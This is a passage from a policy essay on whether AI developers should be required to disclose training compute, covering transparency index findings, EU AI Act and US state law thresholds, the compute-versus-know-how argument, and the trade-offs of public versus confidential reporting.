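It is unclear whether compute figures were among the redactions. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The list does not name compute, though the intermediate measures could include it. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute, and a rival could start to work out that progress from a FLOP count and test scores. The redactions therefore fit the efficiency argument better than the argument about model size.

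Anthropic has since published its record of pretraining loss, another kind of data that developers usually keep to themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released the record in December, a month after OpenAI released its own. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Neither record gives a FLOP count, but a falling loss curve shows rivals how quickly a developer's models are improving, which is arguably as sensitive as a compute total.

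Publishing both would reveal more than publishing either alone, because together they would show how much improvement each company gets from its compute. This gives the two companies a new reason to withhold their FLOP counts. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI, so some of the reluctance may come from not wanting to disclose first.

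## The argument for requiring public disclosure

Bommasani and his co-authors have urged governments since 2023 to take transparency more seriously, though none of their papers asks for a law on compute specifically. Put together, the papers support this case:

1. People outside the companies need to know how developers build AI models, so that they can hold them to account, do research and make sensible policy.
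2. Developers can publish this information, since some of them already do.
3. Voluntary disclosure and market incentives have not produced it on compute.
4. Governments should therefore consider requiring it.

Besides the three editions of the index, the argument draws on two policy papers. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers regularly publish standardized reports based on the index's 100 indicators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after a request from Governor Gavin Newsom, sets out principles for state AI laws. Bommasani was one of the California report's two lead writers, but three senior scholars led the project, so it does not reflect only his views.

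The recommendations vary in strength:

| Text | What it asks of governments | What it adds on compute |
|---|---|---|
| First index, October 2023 | Make transparency a top priority in AI legislation, and be precise about it | Calls other topics the most urgent |
| *Transparency Reports*, February 2024 | Require disclosure alongside voluntary reporting | Puts the compute indicators in its model report |
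| Second index, May 2024 | Decide on a minimum level of transparency and intervene accordingly | Nothing specific |
| California report, June 2025 | Consider making developers publish key information; backs no particular bill | Leaves it out of five priority areas |
| Third index, December 2025 | Consider intervening where the market is unlikely to help | Lists it among the most secretive topics |

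In 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote cautiously that the lack of progress "warrants consideration of whether policy intervention is desirable". Their abstract goes further and mentions areas where "more aggressive policy interventions are necessary", but they never say that compute is one of them.

Compute may be missing from the California list partly because of timing. Bommasani and colleagues used the 2024 scores to find topics on which most companies were secretive. Compute averaged 51% that year, against 34% for training data and 15% for the effects of models in use. By December 2025 compute had fallen to 26%, so it would now meet that test more easily. But timing cannot explain why the first index's recommendations, in 2023, singled out only data labor, when compute had the same score of 12 out of 70 points.

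### Why outsiders would want the figure

A law requiring compute disclosure needs a reason specific to compute, beyond the general benefits of transparency for accountability and research. Bommasani and colleagues give two such reasons in *Transparency Reports*. Compute figures show what frontier models cost to build, and they help people judge whether policies that restrict access to compute, such as licensing, would work.

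A more practical reason is that some laws apply to a model based on its training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. Estimates from Meta's GPU-hours put Llama 4 Scout and Maverick each below that threshold. But the Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, so some of the compute used for their teacher model, Behemoth, may belong in the total. Because Meta has not published that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the extra duties should apply.

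Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler make the most developed case for requiring AI companies to publish how much compute they use to train their models. Their article, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), appeared on Our World in Data, a research and data website.

They think AI has improved because developers have used far more compute and researchers have found better methods, which they call "know-how". More compute requires chip factories, data centers and power plants, which take years to build, and governments can restrict the supply of chips. Know-how has fewer limits. Shortages could eventually slow progress if compute has driven most of it, but if know-how has, progress could continue very quickly and leave governments little time to react.

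They compare this to the Industrial Revolution. People at the time could see that output was growing, but how long it could keep growing depended on whether the growth came from longer working hours, which had an obvious ceiling, or from better machines, which did not.

Outsiders have very little information about how much compute companies use to train their models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) says that half of the models are missing from the site's chart of training compute because researchers cannot estimate a figure. The site has no company-reported figures for the leading models over time.

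A simple calculation shows why rough estimates are not good enough. Suppose a new model performs as well as its predecessor would have with 100 times the training compute:

- If the developer used 50 times as much compute, better methods account for a factor of 2.
- If it used 5 times as much, they account for a factor of 20.

Now suppose outsiders know the old model's compute exactly and estimate that the new one used 10 times as much, but could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way. Better methods could then have contributed anywhere from a factor of one third, meaning methods had got worse, to a factor of 300. If the developer instead published both compute figures to one digit, say 1 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^26, the range would shrink to between about 6 and 16.

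The figures alone would not settle the matter, because someone would still have to estimate the 100 from test scores. Treating compute and know-how as separate is also a problem, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips. A shortage of compute would probably slow the growth of know-how too. A law meant to answer the Our World in Data question should therefore cover experiments as well as the final training run, as the 2025 index does.

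### Whether frontier developers could comply

Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2023 that companies could easily be more open, because on 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company had already earned the point. Compute usage was not one of the 82, and by 2025 only IBM and Writer were earning the points for disclosing FLOP.

Frontier developers could produce a compute figure too, since they already have to track their compute to know whether they have crossed a legal threshold. In its 2025 transparency report, Google endorsed the Frontier Model Forum's method for counting compute but declined to give its own figures, mainly to protect trade secrets.

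Bommasani and colleagues found in 2024 that disclosure at large companies often stalled because lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to be consulted first. A legal duty to disclose by a deadline would probably reduce these delays.

Revealing how efficiently a developer trains does not cause the same competitive harm for small models as for frontier ones. A company that voluntarily publishes its figures alone helps its rivals and gets nothing in return, whereas under a disclosure law each company would also learn about the others. The exchange would still be uneven, because the most efficient developer would give away the most, and a company outside the law's reach could read everyone's figures without publishing its own.

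### Whether voluntary disclosure lasts

The 2024 edition of the index shows that pressure can lead companies to write transparency reports even when no law requires them. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. But the gain in compute disclosure did not last, because a developer that discloses compute for one model does not have to disclose it for the next.

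Three editions with changing standards provide little evidence. Social media provides a longer record, which Bommasani and colleagues describe in *Transparency Reports*. Google began reporting government requests to remove content or hand over user information in 2010. Six companies published such reports in 2012, more than 60 did in 2015, and 88 had done so by 2021. New voluntary reporting from the major platforms then declined steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency site.

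The EU's Digital Services Act made reporting compulsory for large platforms, and 19 of them filed in the first round, including X, which had stopped reporting voluntarily. X reported more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages. The legal requirement thus led X to publish useful figures even though they were rather embarrassing for the company.

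Disclosure rules for social media worked poorly because they let platforms choose what to count and how. Readers could not compare the platforms' figures, and outsiders rarely had enough access to check them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want somebody other than the companies to specify what goes into a report, with a standard format and a stated method for each number. For compute, that means one rule for counting FLOP that states whether to include compute used for experiments and teacher models.

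Governments could also make transparency a condition of their contracts, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest. In the United States, this would avoid some of the constitutional problems with forcing companies to speak, because a company that objects can decline to bid. However, the requirement would apply only to developers that want government contracts.

### What the law requires now

The EU already requires developers to document their compute, but only for regulators. The American state laws use compute to determine which developers they cover, but do not require those developers to report the figure.

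| Measure | Who or what it covers | Compute information | Who receives it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general duty | General-purpose models on the EU market; open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk | Training compute, training time, energy | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks that a model meets or will meet the threshold | European Commission | Applies since August 2025 |
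| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No figure required | Nobody | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | No figure required | Nobody | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Models with over 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs | Computing power used to train and run the model, subject to detailed rules | The public | 2023 bill lapsed in January 2025 |

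The EU's Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts, including Bommasani, wrote it. Its documentation form covers compute and energy, but the Act gave the experts no power to make companies publish the answers. Signatories "are encouraged to consider whether the documented information can be disclosed" to the public.

According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the code in full. None of the three earned a compute point in the 2025 index. They have agreed to keep for regulators the kind of information they withhold from the public, which weakens any claim that it is too hard to produce. The EU's penalties for developers that break these rules were due to start on August 2, 2026.

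The public may still learn a little from these laws. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's inclusion suggests that it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can also add models for other reasons. In California, a developer must publish certain safety information when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither rule would help much with the Our World in Data question, since a model just over a threshold would look the same as one trained with a hundred times more compute.

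The American bill, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023, came closest to what Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission write the detailed rules, so the public would have received comparable FLOP counts only if the commission had required them.

### Publishing the figure or reporting it in confidence

Someone who favors confidential reporting can accept nearly all of the argument for disclosure and still oppose publication. Most of the harm to a developer comes from rivals seeing its figures, which reporting only to a regulator would avoid. The regulator can therefore ask for exact numbers, including the compute used for experiments and how compute was divided among teams, where a public rule might produce only one rounded total. It can also inspect the company's records, and the government is the one that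 has to apply the FLOP thresholds.

With private access to Anthropic, METR found that faster growth in compute was not behind the company's recent acceleration, and it did not have to publish any FLOP counts. This comes close to answering, for one company, the question that Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want the public to be able to answer. But METR depended on Anthropic's permission, which a regulator with legal powers would not need.

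Checking matters because companies would have reasons to understate their compute. A low figure makes a developer look efficient and can keep a model below a legal threshold. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors verifying the reports. Lifland wants to make a slowdown in AI development enforceable, since a company could evade almost any limit by using unmonitored compute. An audited report would serve that purpose better than an unaudited number on a website.

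In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say that confidential disclosure to a government agency or a certified auditor may be appropriate in some cases, depending on the policy's aim. But they think policy should often favor publication, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. This argument is more persuasive for safety incidents than for compute, because a journalist may well find a victim before a regulator does but is unlikely to discover a harm by reading a FLOP count.

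A better reason to publish compute figures is that a regulator's conclusions would otherwise be hard to challenge. If an official reports that progress comes mostly from know-how, independent researchers need those figures to test the claim.

Confidential reporting can also end without leaving the public any information. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers training models above 10^26 FLOP to report to the federal government. Bommasani and colleagues found that it was the only one of six policies they studied to require disclosure to the government alone. The order has since been rescinded. If it had required developers to publish their figures, those figures would still be available.

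There is also a case against any mandate. Disclosing a FLOP count does not make a model safer, and Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies can use transparency to head off stricter rules. A company that wanted to avoid limits on what it builds would give up little by accepting a compute mandate. In the United States, the government would also have to show that the requirement fits a sufficiently important goal. A requirement to disclose a single factual number is probably easier to defend than one to describe risks, but a court would still ask how the public would use the number.

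These are better reasons to narrow a mandate than to reject one. Documentation would add little work, since the EU already requires it, and understanding what drives AI progress is important enough to justify some loss of secrecy. The damage to the most efficient developers is harder to justify.

Regulators could reduce that damage by publishing only an industry total. The total would show how fast compute was growing overall, but not which models had improved because of it. It would also protect secrets less well than it seems, because if it covered four companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn how much compute the other three had used together.

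Another option is to give regulators exact figures immediately and publish rounded ones for each model a year later. By then the information would be less useful to rivals, and researchers could still study long-run trends. But if know-how suddenly began to drive much faster progress, the public would find out a year late.
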